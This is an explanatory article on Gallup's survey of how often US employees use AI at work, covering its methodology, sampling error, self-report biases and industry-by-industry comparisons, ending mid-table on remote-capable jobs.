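# Gallup's January 2026 finding that 12% of US workers use AI daily

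## What did Gallup ask, and what did it find?

In January 2026 the polling company Gallup published figures on how often US employees use artificial intelligence (AI) at work. Twelve percent said they used it every day, 26% at least a few times a week, and 46% at least a few times a year, while 49% said they never used it. The figures come from a web survey of 22,368 employees that ran from 30 October to 13 November 2025. By August 2026 the first three shares had risen to 16%, 32% and 53%, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page of running results.

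George Gallup founded the company in 1935 as the American Institute of Public Opinion. Today Gallup is a private, employee-owned firm in Washington, D.C., that offers management and workplace consulting and conducts opinion polls. It writes its reports on AI at work largely for employers and tends to end them with advice on managing adoption.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* dates the Gallup report to 25 January, while The HR Digest's *Gallup Explores Workplace AI Use* dates it to 26 January. The earlier date is better supported, because *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried on the morning of Sunday, 25 January, already gave the 12% figure, the sample size and the field dates.

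### The survey and the panel

Gallup runs its Workforce survey every quarter. It first asked employees about their use of AI in the second quarter of 2023 and has published results for that quarter, one quarter in 2024, and every quarter since the spring of 2025. The results published in January 2026 come from the fourth-quarter 2025 survey.

According to the method note in *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?* (Kemp, 2026), a republished version of Gallup's article, eligible respondents were Gallup Panel members aged 18 or over who work full time or part time for organizations in the United States. This excludes unemployed and retired people and, on a natural reading of "for organizations", people who work for themselves. A freelance translator who uses AI every day would then not be counted in the 12%.

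The Gallup Panel is a standing group of about 100,000 adults, which the company started in 2004. Nobody can volunteer for it. Gallup invites people it reaches by dialing landline and cellphone numbers at random or by contacting households at randomly sampled addresses. Many commercial surveys instead use opt-in panels, whose members may have answered an online advertisement or come from a customer list. Gallup explains that nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in an opt-in panel, and pollsters need that probability to draw conclusions about a population from a sample.

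Gallup (2022) reported that typically about 10% of the people it invites to its panel join. About 40% of members typically complete a 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. Members can expect around $5 for most surveys. The panel includes both English and Spanish speakers. Groups that leave the panel faster than others include people under 30, people with a high school education or less, and Black and Hispanic members.

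Gallup corrects for such gaps by weighting, which makes some answers count more than others. Each panel member starts with a base weight, which is larger for people who were less likely to be selected. Gallup then adjusts the weights until the sample resembles the country in gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. As a hypothetical example, if people under 30 made up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of their answers would count about double. Adjusting for age can upset the balance by region or education, so Gallup usually uses a procedure called raking, which adjusts for each characteristic in turn and repeats the cycle until all of them fit.

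The targets come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The targets describe all US adults, employed or not.

Gallup can reach about 80,000 panel members by email for a web survey, and not all of them are employed. Yet the four waves from May 2025 to February 2026 collected about 88,000 completed surveys. Even allowing for turnover in the panel, many people must have answered in more than one wave.

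### Seven answers and three groups

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role and offers seven answers. The first is "daily", the next three are a few times a week, a month or a year, and the last three are once a year, less often than that, and never. The answers are employees' own estimates of frequency. They don't measure how long each session lasts or how much of the work AI does, so an employee who asks a chatbot one question each morning and a programmer who uses an AI coding tool all day would both answer "daily."

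Gallup asks employees about their own use of AI, whoever supplies the tool. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed Gene Walinski, a Home Depot store associate in Florida who consults an AI assistant on a personal phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. Home Depot had neither asked for this nor tried to stop it. Gallup would count an employee with that habit as a daily user. It asks separately whether the employer has introduced AI, and 38% of employees in the same survey said yes.

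From the seven answers Gallup builds three groups, each of which contains the one before:

- Daily users are the employees who use AI in their role every day.
- Frequent users are those who use it a few times a week or more, daily users included.
- Total users are those who use it a few times a year or more, frequent users included.

The three headline percentages therefore overlap, and adding them together makes no sense. The sum of 12, 26 and 46 is 84, but it counts every daily user three times and everyone who uses AI a few times a week twice. Subtraction, on the other hand, recovers how the answers divide:

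| Answer | Share of employees | Running total | Group complete at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | 12% | Daily users |
| A few times a week | 14% | 26% | Frequent users |
| A few times a month or a few times a year | 20% | 46% | Total users |
| Once a year or less than once per year | 5% | 51% | None |
| Never | 49% | 100% | None |

The 14%, 20% and 5% shares are differences between rounded numbers, so each may be off by about a percentage point. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, Gallup's own account of the wave, reports the 12%, 26% and 49% figures but describes total use only as flat. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* confirmed the 46% figure the following quarter, reporting that half of employees were now total users, "up from 46% last quarter".

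The typical AI user in late 2025 looks rather casual. Of the 46% of workers classed as total users, only about a quarter used AI every day. A larger share, 20 of the 46 percentage points, used it a few times a month or a few times a year.

Gallup's 46% "total" leaves out the 5% of employees in the fourth row, who use AI in their role but hardly ever. Subtracting 46 from 100 gives 54%, which overstates the share of non-users by about five points, since only 49% said "never". The other 51% use AI at work at least on rare occasions. The same answers can support both "fewer than half of employees use AI" and "just over half use it", depending on whether the writer counts the rare users.

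### The starting point in 2023

When Gallup first asked the question, in the second quarter of 2023, 21% of employees were total users and 11% were frequent users, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* cites Gallup's chart as showing that 4% were daily users. The first wave had 18,871 respondents. Gallup's method note dates it to 11 to 25 May 2023 and lists the same days for the 2024 wave, so one of the two entries may be an error.

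| Group | Second quarter of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 4% | 12% |
| Frequent users | 11% | 26% |
| Total users | 21% | 46% |

Over two and a half years, the shares of total and frequent users slightly more than doubled, and the share of daily users roughly tripled, from 4% to 12%. The tripling is approximate because rounding has a large effect on a starting share as small as 4%. For example, the true increase could be a factor of 2.6 (from 4.4% to 11.6%) or 3.4 (from 3.6% to 12.4%). Daily use grew the least in percentage points, gaining 8, compared with 15 for frequent use and 25 for total use.

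The tools changed a lot in that time. In May 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, was less than six months old. Google had only just opened its competitor Bard, later renamed Gemini, to the general public. Microsoft was still testing an AI assistant for its office programs with a limited number of business customers. An employee who wanted to use a chatbot for work then would usually have had to find one themselves.

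By late 2025, workers often got AI tools through their jobs. Microsoft and Google had built assistants into the software many people use to write emails and documents, and some employers had chosen an official tool or made their own. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California who began with ChatGPT and moved to Gemini when the school district adopted it. They also interviewed Andrea Tanzi, an investment banker at Bank of America who uses the bank's internal chatbot for administrative tasks. The 4% and 12% figures both come from a question about "AI", but the word covered quite different products at the two times, and the later products were more capable and much easier to get.

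### How many people is 12%?

Gallup reports shares of employees, so converting them to numbers of people requires an outside count. The nearest official one is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), which puts seasonally adjusted employment in November 2025 at 163.7 million people. That count refers to the week of 9 to 15 November, and Gallup's survey closed on the 13th. There is no October count because the federal government shutdown stopped the Bureau from collecting household data that month.

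Twelve percent of 163.7 million is 19.6 million. That is somewhat too high as an estimate of daily users, since the official count takes in several kinds of worker whom Gallup does not survey. It begins at age 16, and about 1.9 million of the people in it are 16 or 17. It also includes about 10.3 million people who are self-employed without having incorporated their business, and fewer than 100,000 who work unpaid in a family business or on a family farm. Without these groups some 151.5 million employees remain, and the shares convert as follows:

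| Group | Share of employees | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 12% | 18 million |
| Frequent users | 26% | 39 million |
| Total users | 46% | 70 million |
| Employees who never use AI in their role | 49% | 74 million |

The Bureau's count of 151.5 million still doesn't exactly match the group Gallup surveyed. The Bureau classes people who own an incorporated business as wage and salary workers, and it is unclear how many of them would tell Gallup that they work for an organization. Nearly 600,000 others work for private households, for instance as nannies or housekeepers, and probably would not. The count also leaves out members of the armed forces, because it covers only civilians. These groups are too small to change the estimate of daily users much. Gallup's margin of sampling error matters more. It is plus or minus one percentage point, or about 1.5 million people,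 which gives a range of roughly 17 to 20 million daily users in November 2025.

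## How exact is the 12% figure, and what can it miss?

Sampling error is unlikely to have moved the 12% figure by more than about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. Other errors could be larger, and a bigger sample would not reduce them. Employees may overlook AI built into other software, misjudge how often they use it, or prefer not to admit using it. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

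### Sampling error

Gallup heard from about 22,000 employees out of some 150 million. A different random draw would have given a slightly different percentage, and the margin of sampling error describes how different it is likely to be. For a simple random sample, in which every answer counts equally, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. The square root gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. With p = 0.12 and n = 22,368, the margin comes to 0.0043, or about ±0.4 percentage points.

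That is too small for Gallup's survey, because Gallup weights the answers. When a few people's answers get much of the total weight, the result depends more on who those people happen to be. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the survey's variance (the square of its standard error) divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. A common approximation multiplies n by the sum of the squared weights and divides by the square of the summed weights. In the earlier example, people under 30 are 20% of adults but 10% of respondents, so their weight is 2, everyone else's is 0.89, and the design effect is 1.11.

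Kemp gives Gallup's design effect as 2.26 for the fourth-quarter 2025 wave, much larger than the 1.3 Marquette Law School (2024) reported for a national poll of 1,005 adults. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, here about 1.5, so the 12% has a margin of about ±0.6 points. Gallup's 22,368 weighted answers are about as informative as 9,900 answers from a simple random sample.

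Gallup's published margin of ±1.0 point for the wave is the worst case, which occurs at 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. There the simple formula gives ±0.66 points, and the design effect raises it to ±0.99. Fortune (2026) gives a margin of ±0.9 points for the next wave, which surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. That is about 1.4 times the simple figure at 50%, which implies a similar design effect of about 2.

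Sampling error alone puts daily use between 11.4% and 12.6%. Gallup also rounds results to whole numbers, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 11.5% to 12.5%. Allowing for both widens the range to roughly 11% to 13%.

The large sample narrows the margin of error less than its size suggests, because halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. Gallup puts the margin of a typical 1,000-person poll at ±4 points and notes that larger samples improve accuracy only marginally. This wave had 22 times as many respondents, but its margin is only about a quarter as wide. The extra respondents matter more for estimates about smaller groups. With the same design effect, a 12% share among 1,000 employees in one industry would have a margin of about ±3 points.

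### Changes between waves

A change between two waves has a wider margin of error than either figure, since chance affects both. For two separate samples, the margin of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* describes the previous wave, in which Gallup surveyed 23,068 employees in August 2025, with a design effect of 2.46. The margins in the last column are calculated from the sample sizes and design effects and are not Gallup's own figures.

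| Group | August 2025 | November 2025 | Change in points | Margin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 10% | 12% | +2 | ±0.9 |
| Frequent users | 23% | 26% | +3 | ±1.2 |
| Total users | 45% | 46% | +1 | ±1.4 |

Chance would not easily explain the increases in daily and frequent use. The one-point rise in total use is within its margin of error, which supports Gallup's description of total use as flat.

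Because the figures are rounded, the reported rise in daily use from 10% to 12% could be anywhere from one to three points, though even one point would slightly exceed the margin of ±0.9. The change in total use could be anywhere from zero to two points. "Flat" is a fair reading of the rounded figures, but they can't rule out modest growth, since a two-point rise would exceed the margin of ±1.4.

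The calculation also treats the waves as separate samples, although many panel members probably answered both, which would make the true margins narrower. If the August sample happened to include too many AI enthusiasts, some of them would also be in the November sample, and part of the error would cancel out in the subtraction. For example, if half of each wave's respondents answered both and their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the margin would fall to about ±0.7 for daily use and about ±1.2 for total use. The one-point rise in total use would still be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

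### What employees count as AI

EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) reproduces Gallup's question word for word. The question doesn't define AI or give examples, so respondents have to decide for themselves whether an automatic meeting summary or a suggested email reply counts.

Anton Dahbura, an AI expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks Gallup's figures are probably too low because AI is quickly becoming part of business applications and workers may not realize they are using it. His comments appear in WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*, which covers a related Gallup report. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) raises the same concern about self-reports in general, with spell checking and autocomplete as examples. Neither source estimates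 how much use goes unreported.

A more detailed question does not fully solve the problem. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a survey of European workers that describes what the technology does and names examples, but says the survey is still likely to catch only the tools that workers notice. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the share of workers who reported using AI had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of enterprises using it. This is good evidence that workers' reports can show where AI use is high or low. It is weaker evidence about the overall level, because the correlation would be the same if every worker figure were half the true one.

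If respondents forget about autocomplete, 12% is probably a minimum for the share of jobs that involve AI every day. The omission matters little to a reader who only wants to know how many employees deliberately use a chatbot every day. Leaving "AI" undefined could also affect the trend. If software companies put an "AI" label on features that people already use, more employees may report using AI without having changed how they work.

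### How reported use compares with logged use

The most direct test would compare each worker's answer with a log of their AI use. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of people using the AI assistant Copilot at work, listed this comparison as future research. The closest evidence comes from small studies of chatbot users and larger studies of phone and social media use.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 ChatGPT histories that users had exported and donated. Voncken did not link answers to histories, so the comparison is between groups. Activity on a typical day and minutes per session were similar in both. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed, which Voncken considers a modest difference. Groups this small can suggest that people have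 a reasonable idea of how much they use ChatGPT, but they can't establish whether people tend to overstate it.

Research on other technology suggests that people's memory is less accurate, at least for time. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports of screen time came within 5% of the logged time. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an extreme case, an experiment in which 49 college students reported an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook while software on their computers logged 26. The software missed any use on phones, so the real gap was probably smaller. But a systematic review cited in *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* found over-reporting and under-reporting in similar proportions of studies.

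Gallup asks how often workers use AI, however, and people seem to judge frequency better than time spent. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their donated data, allowing a tolerance of 25%. About 60% of users gave an accurate range for the time they spent, and almost all the others overestimated it. For how often they used TikTok, 74% were accurate, and about two-thirds of the others underestimated it.

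Offering ranges instead of asking for an exact number may also help. In *Wired to be connected?*, people who chose a higher range for their daily Facebook use generally had higher logged use, but those who chose 10 to 20 minutes had a logged average of 24. Only 38 people took part in that comparison. The period people have to remember also seems to matter, and Gallup's question doesn't specify one. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* tracked the phones of 495 adolescents, who averaged 1.64 hours of social media use. They reported 1.44 hours when asked about the past year, but 1.63 when asked just after the tracking.

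The most likely error in the 12% figure comes from respondents choosing an answer next to the correct one. If one in ten of the 14% who answered "a few times a week" actually used AI every working day, daily use would be 13.4%, a shift more than twice the margin of sampling error. The 26% figure for frequent users is more reliable because it includes both answers, so this mistake would not change it. The TikTok results suggest that such mistakes would make the 12% figure too low, while Voncken's results weakly suggest that they would make it too high.

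People may describe how they use AI less accurately than how often they use it. Voncken found that survey respondents mostly described paragraph-length prompts, while the logs contained many more one-line prompts. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people, who underestimated how often they asked AI to make personal judgments for them. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied two years of logs from 800 software developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote and deleted much more code and switched contexts more often, yet in a separate survey 62 developers reported little change apart from higher productivity. The survey and the logs covered different developers, which weakens the contrast. Still, these findings are a reason to be more cautious about Gallup's questions on what employees do with AI than about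 its question on how often they use it.

Logs also miss some AI use, since each usually covers only one tool. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of employees at a US national laboratory used its in-house AI tool in any month. The paper calls this a lower bound, because more employees said they had tried outside products such as ChatGPT. Donated logs also come only from people willing to share them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that, among 767 established ChatGPT users whose use the researchers had already measured, those who later donated a second kind of record had used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not. This offers some reassurance, but the comparison can't cover people who would have refused from the start.

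Even an accurate answer of "daily" doesn't show how much someone uses AI, so the 12% wouldn't change if daily users doubled the work they give to it. The logs in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) show how much variation a simple count of users can hide. Over 90% of the workers who received Copilot used it at least once in six months, but average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use to 75% at the firm with the highest. "Daily" is also ambiguous for part-time employees. Someone who works three days a week and uses AI on each of them might hesitate between "daily" and the next option.

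### Reasons to hide or exaggerate

Some employees may know how often they use AI but not want to say. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If everyone answered accurately, the two numbers should roughly match. In a follow-up survey described by the UChicago Data Science Institute, students attributed the gap largely to shame and worries about seeming incompetent. The Hechinger Report points out that students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI, so the 30-point gap is not a measure of concealment.

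A list experiment measures a sensitive behavior without asking people to guess about others. Researchers give one group a list of ordinary behaviors and another group the same list plus the sensitive one, then ask only how many apply. The difference between the group averages shows how common the sensitive behavior is without exposing anyone. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed cheating with AI when asked directly.

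People who admit using AI can face disapproval outside the classroom too. In the experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants treated people worse the more those people had used a language model. They also treated people who reported zero use worse than people whose zero use was observable, perhaps because they doubted the reports. Silicon Canals suggests that some employees fear others will see AI use as cutting corners, and that silence feels safer where the employer has given no clear guidance.

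These pressures probably affect Gallup's survey less than the student results would imply. AI use at work is often allowed or encouraged, whereas the Vietnamese study concerned cheating. Gallup's respondents also fill in a web form, with no interviewer or manager present. Some employees even have a reason to exaggerate, such as not wanting to seem behind at a company that promotes AI. The student studies are poor evidence of how common this is, because they looked at settings where AI use was embarrassing. The evidence is stronger for concealment than for exaggeration, but these studies don't show how to correct the 12% figure for either.

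### Who answers the survey

Typically, about 10% of the people Gallup invites join its panel, and about 40% of members complete a given survey. Roughly 4 in 100 invited people therefore answer, and the share is lower once people who leave the panel are counted. A rate this low is normal for such panels. Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, for example, gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for a survey of US workers in October 2024.

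A low response rate biases the estimate only if the people who answer use AI differently from those who don't. Weighting removes differences that follow from age, education and the other characteristics Gallup adjusts for, but people who match on these can still differ in how willing they are to fill in a web form. Those who avoid computers seem less likely to use AI, so missing them would make 12% too high. Gallup also reports that people with lower incomes take part less often, and neither income nor occupation is among its listed weighting characteristics. Adjusting for education probably corrects some of this. But nonrespondents are the great majority, so if only 10% of them used AI daily, the true figure would be close to 10%, well outside the margin of sampling error.

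Careless answers are another risk, and they matter more when the true share is small. Raynes writes in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* that Gallup regularly checks the quality of responses in its panel. "Daily" is the first of the seven answers in the question's wording. If one respondent in a hundred clicked it without reading, a true share of 12% would appear as almost 13%. Such clicks would raise the figure by about the same amount in every wave, so they would distort the level of daily use much more than the rise from 10% to 12%.

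## Which industries use AI most at work?

Technology workers use AI at work more than employees in any other industry Gallup reports on. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 77% of them used it at least a few times a year, and 31% used it daily. Finance, colleges and universities, and professional services came next, with 62% to 64% of workers using AI at least a few times a year. Retail came last at 33%, about the same as the share of technology workers who used AI daily.

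| Industry | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users | Daily users as a share of total users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% | 40% |
| Finance | 64% | 40% | – | – |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | – | – | – |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% | 26% |
| K-12 education (schools) | 56% | – | – | – |
| Government or public policy | 41–43% | – | 8% | about 19% |
| Community or social services | 41–43% | – | 8% | about 19% |
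| Healthcare | 41% | 25% | 13% | 32% |
| Manufacturing | about 41% | – | – | – |
| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% | 30% |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 12% | 26% |

Most of these figures come from Kemp's article on the survey wave, which gives total use in government, community services, healthcare and manufacturing only as a range. Becker's Hospital Review has the exact healthcare figures. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* gives the 40% for finance, and Jones's *12% of American workers use artificial intelligence in their roles every day* gives the two 8% figures. The manufacturing estimate adds the three-point rise Kemp reports to the previous wave's 38%. The last column is calculated from rounded percentages, and a dash means none of these articles gives the figure.

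The industries that use AI most are those where much of the work is handling text, data or code. In finance, for example, Bank of America banker Andrea Tanzi uses AI every day to pull together documents and data sets that would otherwise take several hours to review, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026).

Gallup's list of ten industries does not include construction, transportation, or hotels and restaurants, where many people work with their hands or face to face with customers. Retail has the lowest AI use of the ten, but an industry outside the list may have lower use.

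### More users or heavier use?

An industry can have many daily users because many of its employees use AI at all, or because those who do use it turn to it often. The share of daily users is the product of the two:

daily users = total users × share of total users who use AI daily

In professional services, 62% of workers use AI and 26% of those users use it daily, so about 16% of all workers in the industry are daily users. In retail, 33% use AI and 30% of those use it daily, which comes to about 10%. Users in the two industries are about equally likely to use AI daily, so professional services has a higher share of daily users only because nearly twice the share of its workers use AI at all. If 62% of retail workers used AI and 30% of them still used it daily, about 19% of retail workers would be daily users.

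In technology, 31% of workers use AI daily, 15 points more than in professional services. About 4 of those points come from a larger share of technology workers using AI at all, and the other 11 come from its users being more likely to use AI every day. If they were only as likely to do so as users in professional services, 20% of technology workers would be daily users.

In technology, 74% of workers who use AI use it frequently. In finance, professional services, healthcare and retail, the share is between 58% and 63%, even though total use in those four industries ranges from 33% to 64%. These four industries therefore differ more in the share of workers who use AI than in how often those workers use it.

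Government and community services fit this pattern less well. They have about the same share of total users as healthcare, but only about a fifth of those users use AI daily, compared with almost a third in healthcare. Their daily use is therefore lower (8% versus 13%) almost entirely because their users use AI less often. Makridis similarly finds that 43% of public-sector employees are total users and 21% are frequent users. Just under half of public-sector users are therefore frequent users, well below the share in the four industries above.

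### What changed in late 2025

Kemp's report on the August 2025 survey and Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025) give earlier figures for six of the ten industries.

| Industry | Total users, August 2025 | Total users, November 2025 | Frequent users, August 2025 | Frequent users, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 76% | 77% | 50% | 57% |
| Finance | 58% | 64% | 33% | 40% |
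| Professional services | 57% | 62% | 30% | 36% |
| Healthcare | 37% | 41% | 21% | 25% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | about 41% | 18% | – |
| Retail | 33% | 33% | 18% | 19% |
| All employees | 45% | 46% | 23% | 26% |

Total use rose most in finance, by six percentage points, and in professional services, by five. It rose three points in manufacturing, which ranks between finance and retail, and did not change in retail. Finance's lead over retail grew from 25 points to 31, and professional services' lead over retail grew from 24 to 29.

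Among the industries that use AI most, however, finance narrowed its gap with technology from 18 points to 13, as total use in technology rose by only one point. Kemp notes that technology's growth came mainly from people who already used AI, since frequent use there rose by seven points. Frequent use rose by the same amount in finance, but finance was also gaining new users.

### Growth since 2023

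Kemp's charts show total use rising in all ten industries between 2023 and 2025. The clearest figures for the whole period are for the public sector, where Makridis reports that total use rose from 17% of employees in the second quarter of 2023 to 28% a year later and 43% at the end of 2025. This 26-point gain is almost the same as the 25-point gain among all employees.

Makridis puts total AI use among private-sector employees at 41%, two points below the public sector. Both figures are below the 46% for all employees, which would be impossible if the two groups made up the whole workforce. The comparison may leave out some employees with high AI use, perhaps those at nonprofits, so the public sector's lead deserves little weight.

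Office staff seem to account for most of the early growth in AI use within industries. Gallup reported in mid-2025 that 27% of white-collar employees used AI frequently, up 12 points in a year. Among production and front-line workers, the share was 9%, down from 11% in 2023. In an industry with many front-line jobs, AI use could therefore grow in the offices without changing for most workers.

### The picture in August 2026

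According to Gallup, daily AI use had reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services by August 2026. It ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries.

| Group | Daily users, November 2025 | Daily users, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 31% | 44% |
| Professional services | 16% | 24% |
| All employees | 12% | 16% |

Daily AI use rose by 13 percentage points in technology over nine months, compared with 8 points in professional services and 4 across the whole workforce. The relative increases were closer together, at about 40% in technology, half in professional services and a third overall. The lowest industry figure hardly changed, if at all, since daily use in government and community services was also 8% in November 2025.

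AI users in professional services must have become more likely to use it every day, because new users alone cannot explain the industry's rise to 24% daily use. If 26% of its AI users were still daily users, 93% of its employees would have to use AI, up from 62% nine months earlier, which is very unlikely. AI users in technology must also have become more likely to use it daily. In late 2025, 40% of them did. That share would now be 44% even if every technology worker used AI, and 57% if total use were still 77%.

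Among all employees who use AI, the share who use it daily rose from 26% to 30%. In late 2025, industries outside technology differed mainly in how many people used AI, but given this rise, that may already be less true. Professional services has probably also moved ahead of retail in how often its AI users turn to it.

### How exact are the industry figures?

Each industry's figures come from a fraction of the full sample. An industry that made up 5% of the sample would have about 1,100 respondents. Allowing for weighting, a total-use figure near 60% for that industry would have a margin of sampling error of about ±4 points, and a change between two waves would have a margin of about ±6 points. For an industry with twice as many respondents, the margin for a change would be a little over ±4 points.

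On that basis, the three-point rise in manufacturing could easily be chance, and the rises in finance and professional services are near the limit of what the survey can detect. The rise of only one point among all employees is another reason for caution. Four of the six industries in the table of changes gained three to six points, so either some of those gains are sampling error or overall use among everyone else was flat or falling.

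Figures for a single industry can fluctuate from quarter to quarter. In professional services, frequent AI use was 34% in the second quarter of 2025, 30% in the third and 36% in the fourth. The third-quarter dip probably doesn't reflect a real decline in use, but it makes the choice of starting point matter. Frequent use in the industry rose six points from the third quarter to the fourth, but only two from the second to the fourth. Among all employees, it rose seven points from the second quarter to the fourth.

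Small differences in rank mean little for the same reason. Finance, colleges and professional services are effectively tied, as are the four industries at 41% to 43%. The gaps between technology, the group just above 60%, the group just above 40% and retail are much less likely to be due to chance.

Respondents also choose their own industry, and some could reasonably choose more than one. Kemp's August report calls the top category "technology or information systems", which could describe a type of work or a type of company. A programmer at a bank might pick technology or finance. If programmers in other industries tend to pick technology, that raises the figure for technology and lowers the figure for the industry they work in. A nurse at a university hospital or an accountant at a car factory has a similar choice.

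Even if workers are sorted perfectly into industries, each industry includes very different jobs. If white-collar workers everywhere used AI at the 27% rate of frequent use Gallup found in mid-2025, and front-line workers at the 9% rate, then in an industry split evenly between the two, 18% of workers would be frequent users. That is a third less than in an entirely white-collar industry, even though people in the same kind of job would use AI equally often in both. But the mix of jobs can't explain all the differences between industries. Under these assumptions no industry could exceed 27%, yet in the same quarter frequent use was 50% in technology, 34% in professional services and 32% in finance. White-collar workers in those industries must therefore use AI more than white-collar workers elsewhere.

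Makridis likewise argues that differences in adoption often reflect the type of role at least as much as the sector's technological sophistication. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. A retail chain's 33% adoption rate may therefore combine heavy use at headquarters with very little on the shop floor.

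### Does another survey give the same ranking?

The Real-Time Population Survey, an academic online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, asks employed people whether they use generative AI for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the results by industry every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Four of their industries closely match industries in Gallup's list.

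| Industry in Gallup's survey | Gallup, total users, fourth quarter of 2025 | Real-Time Population Survey, fourth quarter of 2025 | Real-Time Population Survey, average of three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (compared with "information") | 77% | 70% | 69% |
| Professional services | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Manufacturing | about 41% | 40% | 43% |
| Retail | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| All workers surveyed | 46% | 41% | 41% |

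The last column averages results from the third quarter of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026 because this survey's quarterly results are noisy. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports an August 2024 sample of over 5,000 people, and the survey divides workers among about twenty industries. An average industry would have about 250 respondents if everyone in the sample had a job. For wholesale trade, Bick and colleagues report 48% in the fourth quarter of 2025, 35% in the first quarter of 2026 and 62% in the second. Poleg, whose website charts how much time workers in each industry say AI saves them, also averages three quarters to smooth out such jumps.

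The two surveys rank the four industries in the same order, and their levels are within about two points in three of them. For finance, FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* cites a Federal Reserve economist's figure of 63% of workers using generative AI on the job, close to Gallup's 64%. The economist's 62% for professional services suggests that both of the economist's figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, so they may not be an independent check.

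The seven-point difference at the top may reflect how the industries are defined more than how much they use AI. In the official industry classification, "information" includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications as well as software publishers, while firms that design computer systems for clients belong to professional, scientific and technical services. Many people who would tell Gallup they work in technology would therefore count as professional services workers in a survey that uses this classification. For the same reason, the exact match at 62% looks partly coincidental.

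The academic survey is better evidence than Gallup's single quarter that the gaps between industries have widened. In Bick and colleagues' data, average AI use in professional services rose from 46% in the three quarters beginning in mid-2024 to 63% in the three beginning in mid-2025. Retail rose only from 30% to 31%, so the gap between the two industries roughly doubled, from 16 points to 32. Manufacturing rose from 31% to 43%, which suggests that the small gain Gallup recorded there in late 2025 was part of a real increase.

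The surveys agree on these industries, but Gallup's figure for the whole workforce is five points higher. Because that figure is an average across industries, the surveys must differ more in some of the industries missing from the comparison, or in the mix of workers they include. The agreement therefore supports Gallup's ranking more strongly than its exact percentages, and the comparison doesn't cover education, government or healthcare.

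## Why do some workers use AI daily and others never?

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work people do. In late 2025, employees who could do their job remotely were about twice as likely as other employees to use AI at all. But people in the same occupation also differ widely, which is harder to explain. Workers use AI more often where their employer provides tools and their manager encourages it, although surveys can't show how much of that pattern is cause and effect. Some people who don't use AI object to it or see no use for it. People who have used it for a while tend to find more uses.

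### The kind of work

Gallup counts a job as remote-capable if the employee says they could reasonably do it remotely, wherever they actually work. Kemp notes that these are typically desk and office jobs. A payroll clerk's job could count even if the clerk goes to the office every day, but a plumber's could not.

| Group | Total users, late 2025 | Frequent users, late 2025 | Daily users, late 2025 | Frequent users, 2023 |
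|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable jobs | 66% | 40% | 19% | 13% |
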